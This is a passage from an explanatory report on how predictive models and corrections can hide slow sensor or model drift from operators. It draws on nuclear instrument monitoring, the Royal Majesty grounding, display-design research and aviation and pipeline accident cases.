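The same arithmetic hides model drift. If the estimate from the other instruments drifts 3 °C too high, the prediction is only 0.6 °C too high. The smaller error is an improvement while the thermometer works, but it keeps operators from noticing that the rest of the model has become less accurate, and they may need that part when the thermometer fails.

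Some software for checking instruments in nuclear plants can produce a wrong estimate that still agrees with the measurement. It estimates each signal from a group of related signals and looks for readings that differ from their estimates. In the methods covered in the second volume of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review, the group includes the signal itself. One of these methods, kernel regression, averages stored sets of past readings, giving the most weight to the sets most similar to the current readings. If a sensor starts to read low, the method gives more weight to past sets in which that sensor also read low, so the estimate for that sensor falls too.

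The review calls the fraction of a sensor's error that passes into its own estimate the *auto-sensitivity*. It plays the same role as *w*:

gap = sensor error × (1 − auto-sensitivity)

The gap equals the whole error when the auto-sensitivity is 0, and stays at zero when it is 1 because the estimate moves exactly with the faulty sensor. If the estimate is uncertain by 1%, a sensor with an auto-sensitivity of 0.2 has to drift by 1.25% before the gap exceeds that uncertainty, and one with an auto-sensitivity of 0.8 has to drift by 5%.

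In their review for the Commission, University of Tennessee researchers tried three methods on four artificial, noisy signals. They made each signal drift in turn by two standard deviations. The table shows averages over the four signals.

| Method | Mean squared error without faults | Share of the drift copied into the estimate | Share left in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | 0.010 | 72% | 28% |
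| Multivariate state estimation | 0.082 | 46% | 54% |
| Neural network | 0.077 | 53% | 47% |

Kernel regression was the most accurate method on healthy data, but it also hid the most drift. The researchers measured accuracy as closeness to the sensor readings, so a model that copied every reading would get a perfect score and never reveal a fault. Engineers who choose a model by how closely it matched last year's measurements could pick the one worst at exposing a bad sensor.

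The percentages probably don't carry over to real plants. Most of the artificial signals were only weakly related, and the researchers expected much better results from more closely related signals. They also warned against ranking the methods based on one data set.

A faulty sensor can also shift the estimates for working sensors. In the same test, those estimates moved by 7% to 41% of the faulty sensor's drift, depending on the signal and the method. An operator might therefore see a gap between a working sensor's reading and its estimate, and request the wrong repair.

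### Corrections that keep up with the drift

With a bias update, the measurement enters the prediction later, as a correction. Let *d* be the drift between two updates and *f* the fraction of the gap that each update removes. An update leaves (1 − *f*) of the gap, and the drift then adds *d* before the next one:

next gap = (1 − *f*) × gap + *d*

The gap stops growing when each update removes as much as the drift adds, so that *f* × gap = *d*. This gives

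steady gap = *d*/*f*.

The reactor's model drifts by 0.1 °C a day. If a daily update removes half the gap, the gap levels off at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 °C. The table leaves out noise and shows the values just before each day's update.

| Day | Error of the uncorrected model (°C) | Correction in use (°C) | Gap on the screen (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
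| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 0.20 |

The formula has the same form as the one for an operator whose sense of the usual gap follows recent readings. Here the software adapts instead, so even an operator who firmly expects a gap of zero has only a 0.2 °C gap to notice, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The evidence of drift is now in the correction, so a screen that shows only the corrected prediction and the measurement omits it.

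A smaller fraction makes drift easier to see but leaves a larger error in the prediction. With *f* = 0.1, the gap would approach 1 °C. A larger fraction copies more of the thermometer's noise into the prediction. If each update uses a single reading, a fraction of 0.5 gives the prediction a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.6 °C.

The update is harmless if the measurement is right, the model's error is about the same in all conditions, and operators need only the current temperature. The prediction they use is then close to the true temperature, even though the model without the update is off by 3 °C.

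Agreement between the model and the measurement is misleading if the measurement is wrong. Suppose the model is sound, but its predictions are corrected towards the readings of a thermometer that drifts downwards by 0.1 °C a day. After 30 days, the thermometer reads 3 °C too low and the corrected prediction is 2.8 °C too low, so the gap between them is only 0.2 °C. The corrections hide a slow cooling of the reactor in the same way.

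A change of operating point can also expose the hidden error in a confusing way. Suppose the model has drifted only at high feed rates and is still right at low ones. The correction is 2.9 °C after the update on day 30, and operators reduce the feed rate the next day. The uncorrected model is now accurate, but the software still subtracts 2.9 °C, so the prediction is 2.9 °C too low. Three more daily updates shrink the gap to less than 0.4 °C. An operator who sees a gap appear with the new feed rate and fade within days can reasonably blame the feed change instead of a month of drift.

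A constant correction also can't fix how a model responds to changes. If the model predicts that extra feed will heat the reactor by 6 °C when the true figure is 4 °C, the predicted and measured temperatures can agree until someone adds the feed.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. The next evening it ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage and reported in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours.

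The autopilot steered along a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. It also calculated the ship's position by *dead reckoning*, which means working out how far the ship has moved from a known position using its heading and speed. The dead-reckoned position was a prediction, and the GPS position was the measurement. If they differed by more than 200 metres, the autopilot would sound a loud alarm.

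About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning too, using the same gyrocompass and speed log as the autopilot. The measured position and the predicted one now came from the same instruments and agreed almost exactly. As a result, the alarm never sounded, and the autopilot no longer corrected for the wind and sea pushing the ship west-southwest.

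The receiver gave a warning by chirping for one second and displaying "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite position) in small letters. But it was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid. The autopilot's manufacturer expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank or unchanging positions and had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark, so an officer at the console saw no change.

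Even with separate instruments for heading and speed, the alarm might not have gone off. Whenever the autopilot accepted a GPS position, it restarted its own dead reckoning from there, which amounts to a bias update with a fraction of 1. An error of 17 miles over the voyage is an average drift of about half a knot, or 16 metres a minute. If the autopilot restarted its calculation every minute, that drift would never have produced a gap close to 200 metres. The alarm was much better suited to sudden jumps. Earlier GPS dropouts had usually set it off, so the officers had probably learned to rely on it.

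The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so even perfect plotting would not have revealed the error. The master visited the bridge several times and compared the chart with the electronic map, and both showed the ship on its track.

The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculates position from radio stations on land. It showed the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, but the investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

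At about 18:45 on the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he saw no need to confirm it because the GPS and map showed the ship on course.

The second officer took over at 20:00. He did not see the next buoy but told the master he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and finally blue and white water ahead. The red lights were on Nantucket, and ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see them. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing, and the ship grounded at 22:25.

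The depth alarm could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes earlier. The crew normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but on this voyage it was still at zero, the setting for harbours.

The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on automation, inadequate training, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. The cable failed suddenly, but the error in position grew slowly, much as a drifting model's error would. The main difference from the reactor is that the console showed no valid measurement, so the officers had to get one from another room, from the depth sounder or by looking outside.

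### What makes a comparison independent

Two values are an independent check for a particular fault if that fault cannot move both together. The Loran-C receiver did not depend on the GPS antenna cable, but the hourly positions on the chart did. The number of values on a screen is therefore a poor guide to how many independent checks the operator has.

Close agreement can even be a sign of shared errors. Deantoni and colleagues studied an incubator in which each thermometer had a standard error of 0.289 °C. They calculate that averaging two thermometers reduces this to 0.204 °C, because their errors are independent. If the errors instead had a correlation of 0.9, the average would have a standard error of 0.28 °C, hardly better than one thermometer, even though the typical difference between the two readings would fall from 0.41 to 0.13 °C.

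A model that compares duplicate sensors can agree with a wrong measurement if a single cause affects all the sensors. According to the first volume of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review, such models can't detect these shared failures during operation, but models that use different, related quantities can. For example, a second thermometer in the same reactor pipe would reveal that the first is broken, but might not reveal a deposit that insulates both. An estimate based on the coolant flow and inlet temperature could reveal either problem.

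If engineers fitted the model to records from a thermometer that already read 3 °C too low, its predictions will also be 3 °C too low, even if it no longer uses that thermometer as an input.

Automatic control can hide a sensor's drift. Suppose a controller holds the thermometer reading at 350 °C and the thermometer drifts 3 °C low. The controller reduces the cooling until the reading is back at 350 °C, which leaves the reactor at 353 °C. The reading stays flat, but a model that calculates the temperature from the coolant flow would still show the gap between the reading and the true temperature.

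Hidden sensor errors do not always do much harm. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated ventilation controlled using drifting carbon dioxide sensors. At eight times the normal drift, the controller made a different decision from one given the true level in 7% of cases, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. However, the simulated drift wandered at random, and the building was not modelled on a real one. An operator also can't look up the true level to check whether an error matters.

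Engineers can test for shared inputs by adding an artificial error to one sensor in recorded data and rerunning the model, which is how the nuclear review measures auto-sensitivity. If raising the thermometer reading by 10 °C raises the prediction by 8 °C, the comparison will show only a fifth of a real fault. For a model with bias updates, the test has to include several weeks of updates and a slowly growing error, or it will miss the effect of the corrections.

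An independent reference can reveal a large error even if it is much less accurate than the value it checks. Near the U.S. coast, the *Royal Majesty*'s navigator expected the Loran-C and GPS positions to differ by up to about 500 metres, and the depth sounder gave no position at all. Still, either the Loran-C or the depth sounder could have shown the officers that the ship was far off course.

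## Which displays make drift easier to see?

A slow drift is easiest to see on a screen that plots the difference between predicted and measured values over several weeks, around a line at zero. Two numbers or two overlaid curves contain the same information, but the operator has to work out the difference from them, and people do this poorly. However, some displays that help operators notice a fault make it harder for them to identify the cause.

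### One drift on five screens

Suppose the reactor's prediction drifts upwards by 0.1 °C a day, the gap between prediction and measurement has its usual noise of 1 °C, and the screen adds one reading a day. The table compares five ways of showing these readings.

| Display | What the operator has to do | When the drift stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | Subtract one from the other and remember earlier differences | About day 30, when a typical gap is 3 °C |
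| Two overlaid curves | Judge the vertical distance between the lines | Days 15 to 20 if the reactor is steady and the scale enlarged, otherwise much later |
| Plot of the gap | See whether the points still lie evenly around zero | Days 15 to 20, when hardly any lie below zero |
| Gap with an expected range of ±2 °C | Notice points outside the range | About day 20, when half the points lie outside |
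| Running sum of the gap | See whether the line bends upwards | About day 15, when the sum is three times its usual random variation |

These times are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the operator looks every day. For the two numbers, they also assume that the operator forgets earlier gaps and reacts only to a gap that noise would almost never produce.

With a plot of the gap between predicted and measured values, operators don't have to subtract one from the other or remember earlier gaps. In ten healthy days, about five points lie below zero. In the first ten days of drift, about three do, which could easily be chance. In the next ten days, the average is less than one.

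The time span of the chart matters as much as its type. A trend chart of the last eight hours contains only 0.03 °C of this drift, which is too little to see in any type of chart. Averaging also helps. If each daily point is the mean of 24 hourly readings with independent noise, the noise shrinks from 1 °C to 0.2 °C, and the drift exceeds three times the noise within a week.

### The distance between two curves

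On a chart with two curves, the gap is the vertical distance between them at one moment. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical perception*, argued that people tend to judge the shortest distance instead, which runs diagonally wherever the curves slope. For two parallel lines that rise at an angle *θ* on the screen,

shortest distance = gap × cos *θ*.

When the reactor is warming up and both lines rise at 60°, the shortest distance between them is half the vertical gap, so a gap of 3 °C looks like a gap of 1.5 °C on a flat stretch. If the gap grows from 2 °C to 3 °C while the lines steepen from flat to 60°, they seem to move closer together.

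Cleveland and McGill relied on a few examples instead of testing this on people, because they found the effect so striking. In nine pairs of curves, the lines seemed to converge from left to right, but plots of the actual differences looked nothing like that. Their other example was an old chart of England's trade with the East Indies. A sharp rise and fall in the balance against England around 1760 is almost invisible between the import and export curves but obvious in a plot of the difference.

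In one experiment, 51 people looked at bar charts and estimated what percentage one value was of another. Their average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when they had to compare lengths as when they could compare positions along a common scale. *An experiment in graphical perception* later found the same order, with position judgements the most accurate, then length, then angle and slope, and area last. The gap between two curves is a length with no fixed baseline, but plotting the gap itself turns it into a position relative to zero. Wheeler (2013) similarly says in a blog post, *hanging rootograms and viz differences in time series*, that differences from a straight line are easier to compare than differences from a curve.

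When the reactor runs steadily, both lines are nearly flat and the illusion disappears, but the scale can still hide the gap. On a chart 200 mm tall that covers 0 to 400 °C, a gap of 3 °C is 1.5 mm, not much more than the thickness of the lines. If a chart of the same height plots the gap itself on a scale from −5 to +5 °C, 3 °C takes up 60 mm.

Batch processes are more exposed to the illusion because their values rise and fall during every run. In *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025) describe a purely statistical model whose lactate predictions diverged widely from the measurements during antibody production. A large divergence is visible on almost any chart, but overlaid curves are least useful earlier, when the gap is still small compared with the normal swings of the process. Shahab and colleagues also found that developers of such models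 focus on the technology and often overlook the operators who will use it.

### What a plot of the gap adds and removes

Nothelfer and Franconeri, in *Measures of the Benefit of Direct Encoding of Data Deltas*, measured how much it helps to draw the difference between two values directly. Participants saw either pairs of values, such as two bars side by side, or a single mark showing the difference for each pair. They searched for the one pair whose difference went in the opposite direction from the rest, judged which direction was more common among ten pairs, or estimated the average difference across six pairs.

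Drawing the difference improved performance in all three tasks, by 25% to 95%. The benefit was greatest in the search task and smallest in estimating the average difference. Estimating an average is probably closer to noticing drift than searching is, since an operator has to judge whether many noisy gaps are centred on zero. The participants looked at a few separate pairs with no time axis, so the percentages don't apply directly to a trend chart.

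A plot of the gap between predicted and measured temperature leaves out the original values, which the operator needs to look for a cause. If the gap grows, a chart that overlays the two curves shows whether the prediction rose or the measured temperature fell. It can also reveal a delay. If the reactor warms by 1 °C a minute and the prediction runs two minutes late, the gap plot shows −2 °C, while the overlaid chart shows the predicted curve as a copy of the measured one, shifted two minutes to the right.

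The obvious solution is to show both the values and their differences, as Cleveland and McGill recommended for the trade figures. Nothelfer and Franconeri describe an experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues in which people found the largest change faster and more accurately when a bar chart also had marks for the differences. This takes more space, since every pair of values needs another plot.

An expected range helps operators judge a single reading. With limits of ±2 °C, about one point lies outside the range in the first ten days of drift, and about three in the next ten. But the range can also distract operators from a pattern across readings. Ten gaps in a row between 0 and +2 °C are all within the range, although a model that hasn't drifted would produce ten in a row above zero only about one time in a thousand. An operator who uses the range only as an alarm threshold can miss this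 pattern.

The running sum does on the screen the adding that Gai's observers seem to have done in their heads, and the total is still there after a shift change. After *n* days of drift, the sum averages 0.1 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, while noise alone would give it a standard deviation of √*n*. In the table, the sum starts on the day the drift begins.

| Day | Drift (°C) | Average running sum (°C) | Standard deviation from noise alone (°C) |
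|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 12 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 21 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 46.5 | 5.5 |

In practice, nobody knows when to start the sum. After 100 days without drift, noise would typically have moved the sum 10 °C above or below zero, so its height means little and the operator has to look at its slope. A constant offset produces a straight, sloping line, and a growing drift produces a curve that gets steeper.

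The running sum is also easy to misread. A sum of pure noise rises and falls in long stretches that look like trends, so an untrained operator might see drift where there is none. A harmless offset of 0.2 °C makes the sum climb by 6 °C a month. A newcomer might also mistake a running sum of 46.5 °C for an error of that size.

### Pen recorders

Chemical plants once relied on chart recorders, in which a pen draws the measured value on a moving strip of paper. In *Malfunction of Process Instruments and Its Detection Using a Process Control Computer*, Anyakora (1971) collected failure records for about 9,500 instruments from three chemical works and described how operators found the faulty ones.

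Operators compared an instrument's reading with its past readings, the value they expected, a duplicate or related instrument, or the position of a control valve. Sometimes they also relied on what they could see, hear or smell in the plant. Like the pilots in the autopilot studies, they had no computed prediction.

A pen recorder helps operators notice faults because many faults leave a trace with a recognisable shape. Anyakora sketches traces that sit at zero or full scale, swing in regular cycles, become unusually noisy or drift. An operator can spot a reading stuck at full scale from a single number, but can see cycles, noise and drift only by following the readings over time. Anyakora thought that an operator usually first suspects a fault when a familiar pattern begins to change.

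Lees reports in *The Contribution of the Control System to Loss Prevention* that operators did most of the detection of faulty instruments at the time, often from fairly obvious signs. Lees and Anyakora had earlier found chart recorders particularly valuable when the signs were not obvious. Lees adds that recorders make it easy to take in information and learn how a process behaves.

This evidence comes from working plants, unlike that from the laboratory studies, but it doesn't include a controlled comparison of recorders with other displays. An operator also can't tell from one instrument's trace whether the sensor or the process is drifting, for the reason Klymenko proved, and needs a second source to find out.

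Anyakora suggested displays such as a plot of flow against valve position, which should follow the same line as long as the valve and the flow meter both work. If the meter begins to read low, new points fall below that line, even when the flow varies so much that a trend chart would look normal. A reactor operator could plot outlet temperature against coolant flow in the same way, at a constant feed rate. The points would also leave the line if the catalyst aged, so the plot shows that the relation has changed but not what caused the change.

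The choice of axes can make irregularities much easier to see. Anyakora describes an example by Bowen in which a rocket engine's swivelling mount responded slightly abnormally to a command. The irregularities were almost unnoticeable on a pen recording but were clear in a phase plane, which plots a quantity against its own rate of change. Anyakora offered such displays as illustrations and did not test them on operators.

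### Displays that draw the physics

An *ecological interface* extends this idea to the whole process by showing the physical relations between variables as well as their values. *Memory recall in a process control system* (Vicente, 1992) tested one on a simulated plant in which pumps, valves and heaters supply two tanks of warm water.

A conventional display showed the settings of the components and the temperature, volume and outflow of each tank. The ecological display added flows, heating rates, and a balance of water and energy for each tank. The water balance looks like a funnel. Its width at the top shows the inflow, its width at the bottom shows the outflow, and its height shows the volume. If the bottom is wider than the top, the volume should be falling, so an operator who sees the volume rise knows without calculating that something is wrong. This prediction comes from the conservation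 of mass, so it can't go out of date as a statistical model can.

Experts and novices watched sequences of normal operation, single faults and physically impossible behaviour. After each sequence, they recalled the system's final state and diagnosed the system. They diagnosed it better with the ecological display, and better remembered the variables that mattered most for the diagnosis. As in Gai's experiments, the participants knew they had to look for problems.

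The balances are accurate only if the sensor readings used to calculate them are accurate. Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, a thesis at the University of Illinois, points out that the designers of ecological interfaces had assumed that sensors could measure everything the graphics needed and would not fail. Reising dropped these assumptions in tests on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some versions of the ecological display calculated the physical relations from dedicated sensors, and others from sensors further away. Reising compared these versions with a conventional diagram of the plant that showed digital readings.

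When a display calculates a value from distant sensors, a small error in one sensor can cause a large error in the result. Suppose a pipe carries 100 litres a minute and splits into two branches, and a meter on the larger branch reads 90. A display without a meter on the smaller branch can calculate its flow as 100 − 90 = 10. If the meter on the main pipe reads 2% too high, the calculated flow is 12, an error of 20%. The energy balance for whatever the smaller branch feeds is then wrong too, and the drawing doesn't show that the meter on the main pipe is the cause.

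In Reising's experiment, the physical relations seemed to help operators diagnose problems in general when the relations came from dedicated sensors, but less so when they came from distant ones. Even with distant sensors, operators were better at detecting problems and at general reasoning about them than with the conventional display, but their diagnoses were less accurate. Overall, neither display was better for diagnosis or control. Sensor failures did not worsen steady-state control with either display.

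An operator might notice a drifting flow meter sooner from a graphic of the reactor's energy balance, calculated from the feed and coolant readings, than from a page of numbers. The operator might then blame the reactor instead of the meter, because the graphic shows the reactor out of balance. Marking which readings feed each graphic would at least show the operator where else to look. Reising did not test an AI model, but an AI model's prediction is also a derived quantity and depends on distant sensors in much the same way.

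### Seeing the whole plant

A control room may have hundreds of measured values, so operators can't study a separate plot of the gap between prediction and measurement for each. Overview displays instead summarise the plant on one screen. Vargas (2015), in *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design for Control Room Operator Level 1*, compared three prototype overview displays in a study of 48 experienced control-room operators, who watched for deviations while also looking after a second simulated system.

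- **Calm Water** shows nothing for a normal value. A deviation appears as a coloured tag, and its distance above or below a centre line shows how large it is.
- **Heat Map** uses coloured gauges, with indicators for present and past states.
- **Visual Thesaurus** uses gauges of different shapes with coloured outlines.

Operators performed best overall with Calm Water, and most of them preferred it. They also did better on the second system with Calm Water than with Heat Map, which they liked least. They responded most slowly and reported the highest workload with Visual Thesaurus, though it helped them somewhat to understand the state of the plant.

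The result fits the research on graphs, because Calm Water shows the size of a deviation by position, while Cleveland and McGill rank shading last. But the prototypes differed in many other ways. The blank background may have mattered just as much, since a single tag stands out against it.

These displays show deviations that software has already sorted into categories, so operators do not have to separate a small drift from noise. A Calm Water display of the reactor's gap would stay blank until the gap crossed a limit. The gap would then be easy to notice, but in the weeks before, the display would show less than a simple trend chart.

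### Uncertainty ranges

Many displays draw a band around the prediction to show how far it might be from the true value. The band can help reveal drift if its width reflects the errors of a model that hasn't drifted and the measured value appears on the same chart. For example, if the band around a reactor's predicted temperature is ±2 °C and the prediction drifts upwards, the measured temperature falls below the band more and more often.

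Operators learn to ignore a band that is too narrow. If the band covers only the model's uncertainty of ±0.3 °C and leaves out the noise, about three quarters of the readings fall outside it on a normal day.

A band that adapts to recent gaps can hide the drift. Suppose the software sets the width to twice the typical size (the root mean square) of the last 30 daily gaps. This gives ±2 °C in a healthy month but ±4.1 °C after 30 days of drift, so the gap of 3 °C lies well inside the band. The wider band accurately reflects how poor the predictions have become, but an operator who checks only whether the measurement is inside it will conclude that all is well. A thin outline of the original band would make the change visible.

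A narrow confidence band shown without measurements mostly makes viewers more confident in the prediction. The model calculates the band from the same inputs and assumptions as the prediction, so if the prediction drifts, the band usually moves with it. A forecast that begins where the measurements end has the same problem. *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (Messi, Pärn and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen for monitoring indoor air that extends the measured curve with a dashed forecast and a confidence band. To judge such forecasts, viewers would need to see yesterday's forecast beside the measurements for the same period.

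Messi and colleagues tested the whole interface, not the forecast. Forty-two participants used a conventional version, and 43 used one with an AI chat assistant and a screen that adapted to their questions. Participants had to look up air-quality values, find the dimensions of doors and a light, and identify a faulty sensor.

The median time to find the faulty sensor was 173 seconds with the conventional version and 111 seconds with the assistant. Across all tasks, the assistant cut the median time from 947 to 641 seconds and reduced reported workload. Accuracy rose from 71% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

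The groups were recruited in successive rounds, without random assignment, and saw data averaged over different periods. About half of all responses were unusable. The participants, mostly students, knew that one sensor was faulty and had to find it, so the study doesn't show whether the assistant would help anyone suspect a fault. The interface marks a sensor in red if it has sent nothing for 24 hours, but a drifting sensor keeps sending readings.

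### Explanations and warnings

An explanation of a prediction typically lists the inputs that influenced it most, or similar past cases. This can help an operator who already suspects a problem. For example, if the model's prediction for the reactor depends mainly on a coolant reading that the operator knows is wrong, the explanation points to the cause.

An explanation of the model's prediction is less useful for noticing drift. If the catalyst has aged and the model has no input for catalyst activity, the explanation will still attribute the predicted 353 °C to the feed rate and coolant flow, just as it did when the prediction was right. An operator may find this reassuring, although it describes only how the model arrived at its number.

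Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, describe a model of cancer treatment that Marai's group helped build. To explain its predictions, the model shows a gallery of the most similar patients. The clinicians who helped develop it liked the gallery, but wider audiences neither used it nor saw its value. In 2025, the group noticed clinicians trusting the model's predictions unconditionally, even when the developers knew that some were wrong. These are anecdotes without numbers or a comparison group, but they suggest that the people who trust the model most will not look at an explanation they have to open and explore.

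Marai and colleagues argue for displays that show a model's limits without requiring a click. One design marks each recommendation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon, depending on how much data supported it. It also shows a prediction from a simpler method beside the model's own, which is meant to make clinicians pause. However, if both methods learned from the same patients, they may share errors.

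The rest of their article is a research agenda, with no test results. They suggest galleries of cases where the model failed, charts comparing its errors on training data and new data, and small charts tracking its predictions and accuracy after deployment. For the reactor, a small chart of accuracy over time would be close to a permanent plot of the gap between predictions and measurements.

They also want such displays to be unobtrusive, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. To mark the limits of the cancer model, designers considered plain text warnings, which Marai and colleagues compare to ineffective legal disclaimers. More prominent markers covered the prediction.

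## What do reports from aviation and industry show?

Accident reports mostly describe operators who saw a large gap between an expected and a measured value and explained it wrongly. The pilots of Air Transat flight 236 and the control-room staff of the pipeline company Enbridge both thought a computer was wrong when there was a real leak. None of the cases below involved an AI model. Only the 2003 North American blackout involved a model that had gone out of date, and the change was sudden.

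| Case | Prediction | Measured value | What was wrong | When operators found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Transat 236, 2001 | Fuel expected in the flight plan | Fuel in the tanks | Fuel was leaking | Still in doubt after 95 minutes |
| Marshall pipeline, 2010 | Oil flow from a model | Oil flow from meters | The pipe had burst | After 17 hours |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Power flows from a grid model | Power flows from meters | The model had outdated inputs | After 45 minutes the first time and 87 the second |
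| Emirates 407, 2009 | Take-off performance for the weight entered | Actual acceleration | The weight entered was 100 tonnes too low | After take-off |
| Texas City, 2005 | None on screen | Liquid level in a tower | The level reading | Not before the tower overflowed |

### A fuel leak blamed on a computer

On 24 August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 with 306 people on board was flying from Toronto to Lisbon. Its flight plan predicted how much fuel should remain at each point on the route, and gauges measured the actual amount. *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the report by Portugal's accident investigators (GPIAA), describes how the two values came to differ.

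At 04:38 a fuel pipe on the right engine began to leak. Procedures required only one fuel check in the next 55 minutes. The pilots did that check at 04:58, when the fuel on board was still within 0.2 tons of the planned amount. The leak had evidently started slowly, since a loss of 0.2 tons in 20 minutes is only 0.6 tons an hour. By 05:45 the aircraft was losing 13 tons an hour.

A few minutes after the check, the pilots noticed that the right engine's oil was unusually cold, with low quantity and high pressure. They suspected faulty readings, searched the manuals without finding anything about this combination, and radioed the airline's maintenance centre. Investigators later found that the leak was drawing extra fuel through a heat exchanger, which cooled the oil. The oil readings were therefore independent evidence of the leak, but the pilots spent half an hour on them without being led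 to the fuel gauges.

As the right wing lost fuel, the aircraft's fuel computer automatically moved 3.2 tons into it from a tank in the tail. GPIAA estimates that this delayed the first fuel message, a warning of an imbalance between the wings, by about 15 minutes. The only sign of the transfer was a green memo that appears on most flights. When the transfer ended, the memo changed from "XFR" to "XFRD".

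The fuel imbalance message appeared at 05:33, after 6.65 tons had leaked away. It was an advisory, which requires pilots only to monitor a system. To correct the imbalance, the captain worked from memory and opened a valve that let the left tanks supply the right engine, so fuel from the left tanks began to leak out too. The printed procedure includes a warning against opening the valve if the crew suspects a leak.

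The pilots noticed only then that the total fuel was far below the plan. GPIAA gives the shortfall as 7 tons in one passage and 8.5 in another. The pilots reviewed the loading documents and the engine readings and found nothing wrong. Cabin crew looked out at the wings and saw no leak, but it was dark. With no warning message and no other sign of a leak, both pilots concluded that a computer was at fault.

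They thought the loss was too sudden and too large to be real, but it had built up over an hour and had already reached 7 tons when they first looked at it. Similarly, an operator who compares a model's predictions with measured values once a month may see a slow drift as a jump and, with no visible cause, suspect an instrument fault.

The pilots did consider a leak. At 05:54 the captain began to supply both engines from the right tanks, to use that fuel before it could escape. But he decided against the leak procedure because he thought it would require a descent to 20,000 feet, where the aircraft would have less range. The right engine stopped at 06:13, and the pilots still thought the fuel readings might be wrong. The left engine stopped 13 minutes later. They glided for 19 minutes and landed in the Azores, where 18 people were injured in the evacuation.

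GPIAA calculates that the aircraft would have landed with about 5.1 tons of fuel if the crew had shut down the leaking engine at 05:45, and with about 3.9 tons if they had just left the valve between the wings closed. The crew's first wrong explanation, that this was an ordinary fuel imbalance, therefore did more harm than their failure to notice the leak in its first hour.

### Two other leaks

Another crew with similar information reached the right conclusion. In June 1997, the pilots of a Virgin A340 from London to Tokyo found a large difference between the fuel in the two wings. They watched it for 15 minutes, then compared the fuel remaining with the amount that should have been left given what the engines had used. The two amounts did not match, so the pilots diagnosed a leak, turned back and landed safely after losing 20 tons of fuel.

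The Virgin crew's comparison uses a simple balance:

fuel on board + fuel used = fuel at departure

Air Transat 236 took off with 46.9 tons of fuel. At 05:36 it had 11 tons left and had lost 7.3, so the engines must have used about 28.6. Fuel on board and fuel used added up to only 39.6 tons. This shortfall rules out a strong headwind or high engine consumption as the cause, because either would have raised the figure for fuel used. It doesn't rule out a faulty gauge. The difference between the wings is evidence against a mistake in the flight plan, which would not have emptied one wing faster than the other.

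Two months after the Virgin flight, the crew of an Air France A320 also found less fuel than expected. They considered a refuelling problem, a wrong fuel load, a leak and a false reading. They knew of several earlier false readings, which made that explanation more plausible. They opened the valve between the wings, as the Air Transat captain later did, and one engine stopped shortly before landing.

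After that incident, Airbus added the fuel balance to its standard checks and told crews to suspect a leak if the sum was unusually low. Air Transat's manual included this instruction in 2001, but the airline had not trained pilots on fuel leaks, and few if any other airlines had either. Crews were supposed to check the balance at waypoints, and the aircraft did not monitor it between them.

GPIAA also criticises the display, which showed the fuel as digital counters and text. Pilots had to calculate the rate of loss themselves while planning a diversion. According to FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew*, the report calls for an automatic warning as soon as the figures for fuel used and fuel on board become inconsistent.

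On Air Transat 236, as in most of the simulator studies of autopilot faults, the process really did change and valid measurements were visible throughout. But on this flight the pilots took 55 minutes to notice the change, then doubted what they saw for at least another 40 minutes.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

The pipeline rupture near Marshall, Michigan, shows how operators can use a model's known weakness as an excuse to ignore the model. Enbridge ran the pipeline from a control room in Edmonton, Canada. A computer model used live pressures, flows, temperatures and densities to calculate how much oil should be flowing through each section, and compared this with flow meter readings. If the two differed too much, it set off an alarm. A 5-minute alarm meant a large imbalance, and 20-minute and 2-hour alarms meant smaller ones.

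The model assumed the pipe was full of liquid. When pressure falls too low, some of the oil can turn to vapour and leave a bubble in the line, which engineers call *column separation*. The model's calculations are then unreliable. Bubbles usually form where the line crosses high ground, or when staff start or stop the pumps.

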